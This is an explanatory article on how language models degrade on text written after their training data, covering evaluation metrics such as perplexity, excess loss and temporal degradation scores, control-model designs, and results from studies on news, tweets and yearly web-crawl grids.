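# How language models generalise across time: what studies over years and over months show

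## What does it mean for a language model to generalise across time?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word comes next in a text. Developers make one by *pretraining*, in which a neural network predicts each word in a very large body of text from the words before it. After each batch of text, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The training text ends at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards, on news, questions and documents written since.

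*Temporal generalisation* is how well a model handles such later material. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it as a model's "ability to generalize well to future data from beyond their training period". Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, repeat that definition and apply it to forecasting the news. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, use the term more widely, for a model's fit to past, present and future text. In their sense, a model that handles old text better than recent text has a "temporal bias" even if both fall within its training period. Below, the term has the narrower 2021 sense. *Temporal degradation* is only the part of a fall in scores on later text that comes from the distance in time, since scores can also fall because the later documents are longer or harder.

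Ordinary evaluation does not measure generalisation across time, because it usually shuffles a collection of text and holds back a random portion for testing, so the training and test documents share the same dates. Published benchmarks often overlap in time with the training data too. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that several of the tasks on which OpenAI tested GPT-3 dated from 2014 to 2017, while the model's web text came from 2016 to 2019. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early handwriting-recognition contest in which the training samples came from Census workers and the test samples from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on samples like those they had trained on did substantially worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later removed the mismatch by mixing the two groups to make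 MNIST, a standard dataset, but developers cannot train a language model on text that has not yet been written.

### How a model goes out of date

Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a free archive that began in 2007, releases a new sweep of pages roughly every month, and developers usually train on many sweeps together. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) collected 114 sweeps from May 2013 to July 2024, each with between 100 and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

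The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, the pretraining data contains nothing. A page that a crawler fetched in 2024 may not have changed since 2012, so a late cutoff does not mean that most of the text is recent. Some models have no known cutoff, including three of the eight that Dai and colleagues tested. Zhu and colleagues count from a model's release date instead, to be sure that no test item had leaked into the training data. But if a model's data ends in January and it is released in September, this method counts eight months of text it never trained on as part of its past.

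Many systems then go through *fine-tuning*, in which developers train the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples labelled with the right answer, such as tweets with their author's party or reviews with their star rating. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, describe three stages: pretraining, an optional round of continued pretraining on unlabelled text closer to the intended use, and fine-tuning. The pretraining text and the labelled examples have their own dates and can become outdated separately. Changes in language can make the pretrained model outdated for any task. The proportions of the labels can also change. In their collection of tweets by US politicians, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the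 2015 labels learns the old proportions, even if its pretraining text is recent. Luu and colleagues consider the two kinds of change difficult to separate and do not try to.

A model's pretraining text can extend past the test period even when its fine-tuning data ends before it. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media*, fine-tuned ten models to detect hate speech on labelled tweets up to 3 March 2015 and tested them on tweets from the next eleven days. The pretraining text of all ten ran to February 2019 or later, which is almost four years or more after the test period. Anyone describing how out of date such a system is therefore has to specify whether they mean its pretraining text or its fine-tuning data.

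### What the studies measure

The most direct measure needs no task. For each word of a test document, the model gives some probability to the word that actually came next. The *loss* on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: zero if the model was certain of the word, and larger the less probable it made it. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per word:

perplexity = exp( (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n )

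If a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91. Their average is 2.07, and the perplexity is about 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words. If the last word is instead the name of a minister who took office after the cutoff, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, its loss rises to 6.91 and the average to 2.82. The perplexity roughly doubles, to about 17, even though the probabilities of the other three words haven't changed.

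Some researchers report differences in loss and others report percentage differences in perplexity. If one model's average loss is 0.15 higher than another's, its perplexity is e^0.15 times as high, or about 16% higher. Absolute perplexities are harder to compare between studies, because researchers average over different units. Software may split "contactless" into two tokens, "contact" and "less", before the model processes it. Lazaridou and colleagues add up the losses of the tokens and average over whole words, whereas Li and colleagues average over tokens, which gives a lower figure for the same text. Zhu and colleagues divide by the number of characters to get bits per character, so they can compare models that split words differently. On Wikipedia, Li and colleagues also compute perplexity over proper nouns alone, so that the measure depends more on facts about the world.

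Dai and colleagues name two drawbacks of perplexity. Outsiders cannot compute it for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, and a rise in perplexity does not necessarily mean that a model does worse on any practical task. Many studies therefore ask the model questions. In a *closed-book* question, the model receives only the question and has to answer from its weights. Lazaridou and colleagues generated 438 of these from a template that asks who held a given government office in a given country or state on a given date. A model whose training ended before an election has no stored record of who won it.

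The alternative is to supply text along with the question. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022), in *StreamingQA*, call this open-book answering. A search component picks passages from a store of dated news articles, and the model uses them to answer. Dai and colleagues test models closed-book and with up to five retrieved articles. They also test models with the article that the question came from, which turns forecasting into reading comprehension. Comparing these results helps to locate the cause of a failure. If a model fails closed-book but succeeds with the article, it lacked the fact. If it is given articles that contain the answer and still does worse on newer ones than on older ones, missing facts cannot be the whole explanation.

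Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, chose four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date, including restoring capital letters and telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. For tasks like these, researchers mostly report accuracy or F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For summaries they often use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the model's wording follows the word sequence of a reference summary. However, *Temporal Generalization* (2025), which applies both perplexity and ROUGE-L to future time steps, argues that ROUGE-L has considerable limitations as a test of generalisation over time.

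### Gap, span and resolution

The amount of time a study covers can refer to any of three quantities. The *gap* is the time between the end of the training data and the date of the test item. The *span* is the whole period a dataset covers. The *resolution* is the length of the time slices used to report results, such as years, quarters or months.

StreamingQA spans 14 years of news articles, from 2007 to 2020, but tests only a short gap. The out-of-date model trained on articles up to the end of 2019, and the test questions come from the four quarters of 2020, so no question lies more than a year past the training data. The articles from the other thirteen years provide training material and the subject of questions about the past. TiC-LM combines long gaps with a fine resolution. A model trained only on the May 2013 crawl has to predict pages from every later crawl up to July 2024, with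 results given month by month.

The width of a study's time bins limits what it can detect. For their news tasks, Luu and colleagues group articles into two-year bins. When a model trained on the 2009–2010 bin is tested on the 2011–2012 bin, the test articles date from anywhere between a day and two years after its last training article, and one score covers them all. That score cannot show how performance changes in the first weeks or months. In one of their scientific tasks, the first bin spans twenty years, from 1980 to 1999.

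Researchers have described one another's work without separating these quantities. Ushio and Camacho-Collados contrasted their analysis of tweets with earlier work that was "relatively long term (over 10 years)", giving Lazaridou and colleagues as the example. They named Luu and colleagues and Agarwal and Nenkova as short-term studies closer to their own. *Mind the Gap*, the paper by Lazaridou and colleagues, is long term by span, since its three corpora cover 12, 33 and 50 years. But its main experiment trains on documents up to September 2017 and tests on documents from 2018 and 2019, roughly two years past training. The researchers move the end of training back, in six-month steps, as far as September 2012, but only in an appendix.

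The supposedly short-term studies cover longer gaps than that main test. Luu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier on tweets from 2015 and test it on tweets from 2020. Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tune on *New York Times* text from 1987–1989 and test on text as late as 2002–2004. The label "short-term" much better suits Ushio and Camacho-Collados's own tweets, where the gap ranges from days for hate speech to between one and two years for sentiment.

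"Long" and "short" are relative. LongEval is a recurring contest in which teams test how well search systems, some of them built on language models, maintain their performance over time. *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2023) describes its 2023 data: a collection from June 2022, a "short-term" test from July and a "long-term" test from September, three months after the collection. The contest has since switched to labelling test sets by the number of months. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "lags", and the two test sets of 2024 were Lag6 and Lag8, six and eight months newer than the training data.

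From here on, a *long* gap is one of years and a *short* gap is one of weeks or months. I use these words only for gaps, not for spans. One study can contain both. In the main test of *Mind the Gap*, the articles from early 2018 have a short gap from the training data and those from late 2019 have a long one. The table ranks the main studies by their largest gap, measured from the end of the training data to the latest test item. For studies of labelled tasks, "training data" here means the labelled data.

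| Study | Span | Largest gap | Resolution | Kind of text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues | 1980–2016 for one task; within 2009–2020 for seven | 17 years for one task; under 10 for the rest | bins of one year or more | tweets, scientific abstracts, news, reviews | F1, ROUGE-L, perplexity |
| Agarwal and Nenkova | 1987–2004, 2001–2018 and 2014–2019 | 15 years | three years; one year for tweets | newspaper text, product reviews, tweets | F1 |
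| Thomas and colleagues | 2013–2025 for web text; 1999–2025 for benchmarks | 12 years (web text) | year; also month for most benchmarks | web pages; news, scientific, legal and other professional texts | loss; benchmark scores |
| Li and colleagues | May 2013 to July 2024 (web crawls) | 11 years | month | web pages, Wikipedia, question sites, software manuals | perplexity |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | 2007–2019, 1986–2019 and 1969–2019 | 2 years in the main test; 7 in an appendix | month | news, scientific abstracts | perplexity; answers to questions |
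| Dai and colleagues | 2020–2024 | 3 years 3 months | month | questions from daily news | accuracy |
| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | 2013–2021, across five tasks | 2 years (sentiment) | one test period per task | tweets | accuracy, F1 |
| Liška and colleagues | 2007–2020 | 1 year | quarter | questions from news | F1, exact match |
| Zhu and colleagues | January 2023 to August 2024 (event questions) | 1 year after release (text) | two months (text) | news, Wikipedia, scientific text; forecasting questions | bits per character; accuracy |
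| Cancellieri and colleagues | June 2022 to August 2023 | 6 months; 8 in the 2024 contest | month | French web pages and searches | quality of search ranking |
| Keller and colleagues | June to September 2022 | 3 months | single months | French web pages and searches | quality of search ranking |

Each of these gaps depends on two dates, the model's and the question's, and changes when either does. The StreamingQA questions about 2020 are about the future for a model from 2019, but they test memory in the models that Dai and colleagues studied, whose earliest known cutoff is September 2021. *OKBench* (2025) lists how some news question sets handle new events. StreamingQA is not updated. RealTime QA draws about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, and Daily Oracle, the benchmark of Dai and colleagues, generates new ones every day, so that some always postdate the newest model.

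Other researchers leave the test material unchanged and train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918 and describes several similar models. These include ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London English of 1800–1875. With such models, an experimenter can set a gap of one year or of more than a century between the training text and the test material.

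## How is the effect of time measured apart from other changes?

Suppose a language model predicts news articles from 2020 less well than articles from 2018. The model may be out of date, but the 2020 articles may also be harder for any model to predict, including one trained on text from 2020. The drop in score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Test material changes for many reasons unrelated to a model's age. Lazaridou and colleagues found that some months have longer documents, which raises perplexity for those months. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova note that tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. Archive coverage also changes. In three web corpora, Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest yearly shift in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more sites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in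 one corpus and tripled in the other two.

Tasks can also become harder over time. Thomas and colleagues built a test in which a model must match each citation in a scientific paragraph to a paper from the article's reference list. If reference lists grow, there are more wrong answers to choose from, and scores can fall even for a model that knows the recent literature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models got worse at this test on later articles but better at questions about later news. Neither trend on its own shows how out of date the models are.

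Later text can even be easier for a model than earlier text. Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained model, to find names in tweets from 2014. Its F1 was 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. Their other RoBERTa models also did best on the 2019 tweets, whichever year their training tweets came from.

The proportions of labels in training data shift over time, as in the politicians' tweets described above. Datasets also grow, so if each year's model trains on everything written up to that year, later models may do better only because they have more data. Researchers therefore train a second model on the same amount of data from a different period and give both models the same test.

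### A control model trained on the same amount of data

Lazaridou and colleagues call the model in their main test, whose training data ends in September 2017, the *time-stratified model*. They tested it on 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019. For the *control model*, they started with the newest documents from the end of 2019, left out the test documents, and worked backwards until the training set was as large as the other one. For each test month they report:

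relative increase = (perplexity of time-stratified model ÷ perplexity of control model) − 1

If one month's documents are harder to predict and raise both models' perplexities by 10%, the ratio between them stays the same. A ratio that rises from month to month means the time-stratified model is getting worse relative to the other model.

The size of the gap depends on how much of the control model's training data comes from the test period. Documents from 2018 and 2019 made up 6.3% of that data for the WMT news collection, 14.5% for scientific abstracts and 34.8% for CustomNews, a larger news collection. The relative increases were 6%, 8% and 16% respectively. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases to the larger shares, so these figures don't show that the language in CustomNews changes more than twice as fast as the language in WMT.

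The control model's training set also omits the oldest documents to make room for the newest, because the training sets are equal in size. It includes text published after most of the test articles. For an article from January 2018, that means two more years of news. No system in use has that advantage, so the comparison probably overstates what a developer would gain by retraining just before the test month.

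Ushio and Camacho-Collados use a similar comparison for labelled tweets, which are much scarcer. Their *out-of-time* training set contains only tweets from before the test period. To build the *in-time* sets, they divide the test tweets at random into four parts. When they test on part i, they draw the training data from the old training set and the other three parts together:

in-time training set for part i = random sample, as large as D_train, from D_train ∪ (D_test without part i)

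They draw three samples for each part and average the results. Judging by their dataset sizes, tweets from the test period make up about 17% of the in-time training data for sentiment, but about 46% for a task in which the model decides whether a name in a tweet refers to a given thing. The small share for sentiment may partly explain why they found no loss on that task.

A model trained on in-time data also learns the label proportions of the test period. For hate speech, the in-time sets contained a larger share of hateful tweets than the out-of-time set, and in-time training raised accuracy by 5.2% on average. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both kinds of set the same proportions, the average gain shrank to 3.1%, and the gain for the large version of RoBERTa fell from 6.0% to −1.0%. They matched the proportions by discarding examples, so the smaller training sets may explain some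 of the change.

### Training and testing on every pair of years

With a control model, researchers measure one gap or a few. With a grid, they can measure all of them. For each of three web corpora, Thomas and colleagues pretrained one model per year, each with 411 million weights and on about 8.2 billion tokens, and tested every model on every year. They write L(s,t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The *excess loss* is:

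ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The baseline L(t,t) is the loss of the model trained on the test year itself, which shows how hard that year's text is for an up-to-date model. Take an invented grid with two years:

| | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2018 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| Trained on 2020 | 3.03 | 3.05 |

The loss of the 2018 model rises by 0.12 between 2018 and 2020 text, which is about 13% in perplexity. But the 2020 model has a loss of 3.05 on 2020 text, so part of the rise comes from harder text. The forward excess loss is 3.12 − 3.05 = 0.07, or about 7% in perplexity. The raw change is the sum of the excess loss and the change in difficulty:

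L(s,t) − L(s,s) = [L(s,t) − L(t,t)] + [L(t,t) − L(s,s)]

0.12 = 0.07 + 0.05

In the other direction, the 2020 model has a loss of 3.03 on 2018 text, while the 2018 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text, so the backward excess loss is 0.03. Comparing only the 2020 model's own losses would hide this, because its loss on text from its own year is higher (3.05). Thomas and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their real grids too: excess loss is higher on text from after a model's training year than on text from before it.

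The measured effect of time depends on the baseline. Thomas and colleagues trained each model once, with a single random seed. If the 2020 model in the example had been 0.02 worse by chance, the forward excess loss would be 0.05, and models from every other year would also look better on 2020 text. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the loss of one common model, trained on all months up to July 2024, from every cell of their grid. However, their models from early months can do worse than the common model simply because they have had less training.

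Excess loss also reflects changes in which sites the archive covers. The 2016 crawl contains few of the sites that Common Crawl added in 2017, while the 2018 crawl contains many of them. If one model is trained on each crawl, the difference in their loss on 2018 pages would count as an effect of time even if the web itself had not changed.

Studies that compare months rather than years also pick up seasonal effects. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on each month of a news collection and tested it on every other month. Each model did best on its own month, but also relatively well on the same month in other years. A gap of six months can therefore lower performance more than a gap of twelve, and a study that tests only one or two short gaps cannot separate the effect of season from the effect of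 distance in time.

### One figure for the rate of decline

Luu and colleagues reduce a grid to a single number, the *temporal degradation (TD) score*. They write S(t′→t) for the score of a model fine-tuned on data from period t′ and tested on period t. For each test period they compare every model with the one fine-tuned on that same period:

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The sign is −1 if the training data is older than the test data and +1 if it is newer. They then fit a straight line through the values of D and take the size of its slope:

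TD(t) = | Σ (D(t′→t) − D̄)(t′ − m) ÷ Σ (t′ − m)² |

D̄ is the average of D, and m is the average training period. Both sums run over the training periods. The final score is the average of TD(t) over all test periods.

For example, suppose models fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2020 have F1 scores of 72, 76, 80, 77 and 74 on a test set from 2018. The values of D are −8, −4, 0, 3 and 6, and the slope is 3.5 points per year. Without the sign change, the values would be −8, −4, 0, −3 and −6. These rise and then fall, so the slope would be only 0.5 points per year and would reflect little of the loss.

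The score is easy to compare between tasks, but it combines the two directions. In the example, training data that is two years too old lowers performance by 8 points and data that is two years too new lowers it by 6, but only the first figure matters to someone about to deploy a model. A straight line also hides any sudden drop, although Luu and colleagues report that in most cases where they found a decline, it was roughly linear. Because TD uses an absolute value, it can never be negative, so random differences between models push it above zero even if time has no effect. For restaurant reviews, TD was 0.26 points, although the loss in performance did not correlate significantly with the distance in time. The result also depends on how researchers divide the years into periods.

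*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) applies the same score to the age of the pretraining text. Its baseline is the model whose pretraining date is closest to the test date.

### Getting worse and falling behind

Luu and colleagues keep the test set fixed and vary the training period, so that differences in the difficulty of test sets cannot affect the result. Agarwal and Nenkova object that evaluation on a single fixed test set "cannot support any conclusions about temporal deterioration", because it never shows how one model's score changes as time passes. They separate two questions. *Temporal deterioration* means that a given model scores worse on later data. *Temporal domain adaptation* means that a model trained on newer data would score better on the same test. With M(i,j) for the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j, they define:

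deterioration score = average of M(i, j+1) − M(i, j)

adaptation score = average of M(i+1, j) − M(i, j)

A negative deterioration score means models get worse, and a positive adaptation score means newer training data helps. A second version of each score compares every period with the oldest available one instead of the previous one.

In the invented grid above, deterioration is the rise of 0.12, and adaptation is the 0.07 that newer training data would recover. Temporal degradation, meaning loss due to distance in time, is therefore closer to what Agarwal and Nenkova call adaptation. Someone who relies on a fixed system needs to know about deterioration, whatever its cause, while a developer deciding whether to retrain needs the adaptation figure.

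A drop in scores over time and a gain from newer training data do not always occur together. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews from 2001–2003 had an F1 of 69.9 for negative reviews from 2004–2006 and 73.9 for those from 2016–2018, but a model fine-tuned on reviews from 2013–2015 reached 78.9 on the same 2016–2018 reviews. The opposite case came from restoring capital letters in newspaper text with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed set of numbers. Scores fell by a statistically significant 0.6 points on average relative to the earliest test period, while newer training data brought a gain of 0.3 points that was not significant. This second case is weaker evidence because each significance test used only ten differences and could easily miss a small gain.

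Agarwal and Nenkova recommend the full grid because a single unusual test year can mislead. They also advise researchers to choose a model's settings using data from the training period, because using data from the test year can exaggerate the benefit of newer training data. Their own grid has no same-period baseline, so excess loss cannot be calculated from their results. They tested models only on later periods because their smallest dataset had only 2,000 tweets a year, too few to set some aside for testing.

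### The metrics proposed at AAAI 2026

At an event of the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, proposed three metrics to distinguish a model's failure to adapt from data that has become harder. They start from a ratio. If A(t,τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, then:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) ÷ A(τ,τ), with values above 1 cut to 1

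This is the same comparison as excess loss, expressed as a ratio of accuracies. The *Temporal Adaptation Score* applies it to averages over the next n periods:

TAS(t) = average of A(t, t+k) ÷ average of A(t+k, t+k), for k = 1 to n

The *Stability Horizon* is the longest time h after training at which the model still keeps a chosen fraction δ of the up-to-date model's accuracy:

SH(t) = the largest h for which g(t, t+h) ≥ δ

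The *Drift Horizon* is the first h at which accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold λ. The running total S starts at zero, and a small tolerance ε filters out random variation:

S(h) = max(0, S(h−1) + |A(t, t+h) − A(t,t)| − ε)

Iovine and colleagues tested the metrics only on images. In one experiment, models classified American school yearbook portraits by gender. For one model trained on portraits from around 1970, accuracy fell from 99% on its own year to 77% on later years, but its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%. Models trained on those later years must have averaged about 86% on them, so more than half of the fall came from the later portraits being harder to classify.

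The other two metrics are less convincing. The Stability Horizon, as defined, ignores temporary failures, so a model that drops below the threshold in its second year and recovers in its fifth gets a horizon of at least five years. The Drift Horizon does not use the up-to-date model, so it cannot separate ageing from difficulty, and it also counts improvements as drift. On satellite images, it averaged between 6.0 and 6.7 years for all six training methods, although their Temporal Adaptation Scores ranged from 43% to 80%. Iovine and colleagues interpret this similarity as evidence of a common limit to adaptation. But they could observe only six years, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model did not cross the threshold in that time. With ordinary fine-tuning, this happened for eight of the ten training years, so the averages mostly reflect the length of the observation window.

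### Changes in the benchmark and in the judges

All of these comparisons need a second model trained on the test period. Outsiders cannot train one for a commercial system, so they often compare its scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, without correcting for differences in difficulty.

Even a good control model leaves some problems unsolved. For 20 years, researchers have used the same news dataset, CoNLL-2003, to develop systems that find names in text. If such a system does worse on modern text, its training data may be too old, or researchers may have spent two decades selecting designs that suit that one test set. A control model of the same design would share any bias from this selection. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) describes experiments intended to separate the two causes.

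When people score the answers, their standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared among votes by the same person.

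Chen and colleagues' correction resembles using a control model. For each model, they estimated how harsh each month's voters were from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Relative judgements needed less correction. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

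## How much worse do models predict text written years after their training?

Most later work on this question builds on *Mind the Gap*, which Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021. They wanted to know how much the usual practice of testing a model on text from the same years as its training data overstates its performance on later text.

Their model was a Transformer-XL, a network that predicts text from left to right and keeps a memory of earlier passages. It had 287 million weights, roughly 15% fewer than GPT-2 Medium. They used three collections of text: WMT, a public archive of news articles; CustomNews, a much larger set of English news they compiled themselves; and abstracts of scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv. On each collection they trained a time-stratified model and a control model, then tested both on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019.

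| Collection | Training text | Perplexity of control model | Perplexity of time-stratified model | Increase | Share of control model's data from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.65 GB | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 395.59 GB | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.72 GB | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

(It is a coincidence that 6.3% appears twice in the first row.)

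The three increases are not directly comparable because the shares in the last column differ. The amounts of text differ even more. If documents from 2018 and 2019 were of average length, the CustomNews control model trained on nearly 140 GB of text from the test period, the WMT control model on about 1.4 GB and the arXiv control model on about 0.1 GB. Dividing each increase by its share would not correct for this, because the benefit of extra text from the test period may not grow in proportion to its amount.

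The increases look smaller when measured as loss. The time-stratified model's average loss per word was 0.06 (about 2%) higher than the control model's on WMT and 0.15 (about 5%) higher on CustomNews. So for most words, it hardly matters that the training data is up to two years old. But these are averages over the whole test period, and on all three collections the time-stratified model fell further behind the control model as the test documents got newer.

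### Other years, longer gaps and other kinds of text

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether the decline was specific to 2018 and 2019 by moving the two-year test period back one year at a time and training new pairs of models. They found a similar decline each time.

The paper's appendix covers longer gaps, using 11 models trained on equal amounts of text and all tested on the documents from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between training and test data grew, and it had not levelled off even for the oldest model, whose training data ended in September 2012.

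On German news, the time-stratified model had a perplexity of 30.87, which is 15.2% higher than the control model's 26.79. This increase is more than twice the one on English WMT news, though these two figures are not directly comparable either. Performance declined most over time on proper nouns and on words that the tokeniser split into many tokens. German forms long compounds, and a name or compound that was rare before 2018 is likely to be split this way.

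Performance on tweets declines by a similar amount. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a version of RoBERTa on tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones. RoBERTa fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so they hid each word in turn and computed a "pseudo-perplexity" from the model's predictions. The model updated to March 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from the last quarter it was trained on and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021, a rise of 13.7% over a gap of 18 to 21 months.

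This rise compares one model's scores on different tweets, so it could reflect harder tweets. However, the late tweets were not much harder for an up-to-date model. The model updated to the end of 2021 scored 4.46 on them, slightly better than the older model had scored on its own quarter. The newer model had also trained on about 29 million more tweets, which accounts for some of its advantage.

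### Names, numbers and new words

Lazaridou and colleagues broke down the WMT results by type of word. The time-stratified model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The names it predicted badly included those of people whose position changed during the test period, such as Jair Bolsonaro, who became president of Brazil, and Mike Pompeo, who became US secretary of state. It also did poorly on terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which belong to public debates that had changed since 2017.

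Performance declined more slowly on common nouns than on names, but common nouns account for most of the overall decline because there are many more of them. Performance also fell faster on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle.

They then looked at words that had recently become common. In CustomNews, about 27% of the distinct words in each test month had never appeared in the training data. Most words in any large collection are rare, so many of these are probably misspellings or obscure names. The researchers therefore counted a word as an *emerging new word* only if it appeared at least 50 times in the test documents and was either absent from the training data or at least five times less frequent there. This left 287 words with 87,636 mentions. They include "Ardern", after Jacinda Ardern, who became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, and "Novichok", the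 nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018.

| Words in the WMT test documents | Perplexity of time-stratified model |
|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 |
| All mentions of emerging new words | 109.73 |
| First mention in a document | 694.95 |
| Second mention, first still in the model's memory | 75.95 |
| Second mention, first no longer in memory | 2,719.25 |

A perplexity of 695 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 700. If the word had already appeared in the same document and was still in memory, the typical probability rose to about 1 in 76. The model can copy a word it has just processed even if it learned nothing about that word in training, so a user can partly make up for what an old model lacks by putting a new name in the prompt.

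The last row of the table probably exaggerates the benefit of having the first mention in memory. Its perplexity is about four times as high as for first mentions, though losing the first mention should make a word no harder to predict than if it had never appeared. The two rows cover different words in different documents, and second mentions that come very late in a long article may be harder to predict for other reasons.

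New words can explain only part of the decline. The 87,636 mentions of them make up less than 1% of the roughly 13 million words in the WMT test documents. Even if the control model had predicted every mention with certainty, these words would account for only about half of the difference in loss between the two models. No real control model predicts them nearly that well, so most of the difference must come from words that were already familiar in 2017 but had become more or less common, or appeared in new contexts.

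### A separate model for each year of the web

The 2021 experiments used news and scientific abstracts, but most pretraining text is ordinary web text. In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues published the yearly grids described in the previous section, using three pretraining datasets: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, but their makers filtered the pages differently, so a pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one group's filter.

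The grids cover 35 models of 411 million weights. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the most efficient use of computing power under a widely used rule. Each test used about 67 million tokens.

In all three collections, excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close together and grew smoothly as they moved apart. Thomas and colleagues found no number of years after which a model suddenly becomes outdated.

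The grids also show that predicting forward in time is harder than predicting backward. Thomas and colleagues consider this natural, because time runs in one direction. Text from 2020 still discusses the events of 2015, but the reverse is impossible. Crawling may add to the difference, because the 2020 crawl includes pages written in 2015 or earlier, so a model trained on it has also learned from some older text.

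Two other studies found the same asymmetry. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports a steeper decline when the test year comes after the pretraining year than when it comes before. The same pattern appears in the results of *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, which fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model from Google, on single years of WMT news. On articles from the years between 2012 and 2016, the version trained on 2012 had an average perplexity of 13.92 and the version trained on 2016 had 13.84, while versions trained on the same year as the test articles averaged 13.65. Perplexity was therefore about 2.0% higher on later text and 1.4% higher on earlier text, over the same distances in time. These percentages are small partly because all the versions started from the same pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

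Thomas and colleagues' crawl years are a less exact measure of time than the publication dates of news articles, because a page that stays online unchanged can appear in the crawls of several years. If copies remain in both the training and the test text, the language of neighbouring years will look more alike than it is. The T5 researchers checked for such copies in their news data and found overlapping passages in fewer than 0.1% of test articles. Their result is therefore a useful check on the web grids, although it covers only five years.

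### How the web collections changed

Thomas and colleagues also measured how the text itself changed. In all three collections, the typical document became longer, and a standard compression program could shrink the text by a larger proportion. The two trends may be related, because longer documents have more room for repetition. In almost every year, the mix of parts of speech and the mix of topics moved further from those of 2013.

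To measure changes in meaning, they used an embedding model, which converts each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and calculated how far each average was from the 2013 average. The distance grew almost every year, and two other embedding models gave the same result.

To put these distances in context, Thomas and colleagues compared them with the distances between the collections in 2013. Over the years, a single collection drifted about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, and about half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. But DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC are filtered versions of the same crawls, so they may not have been far apart to begin with.

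The drift was mostly a shift in the average rather than a change in variety. With the embedding models used for this check, the typical distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than 10% as much as the average did.

Some of this drift comes from the 2017 jump in crawl coverage described above. In January of that year, Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa.

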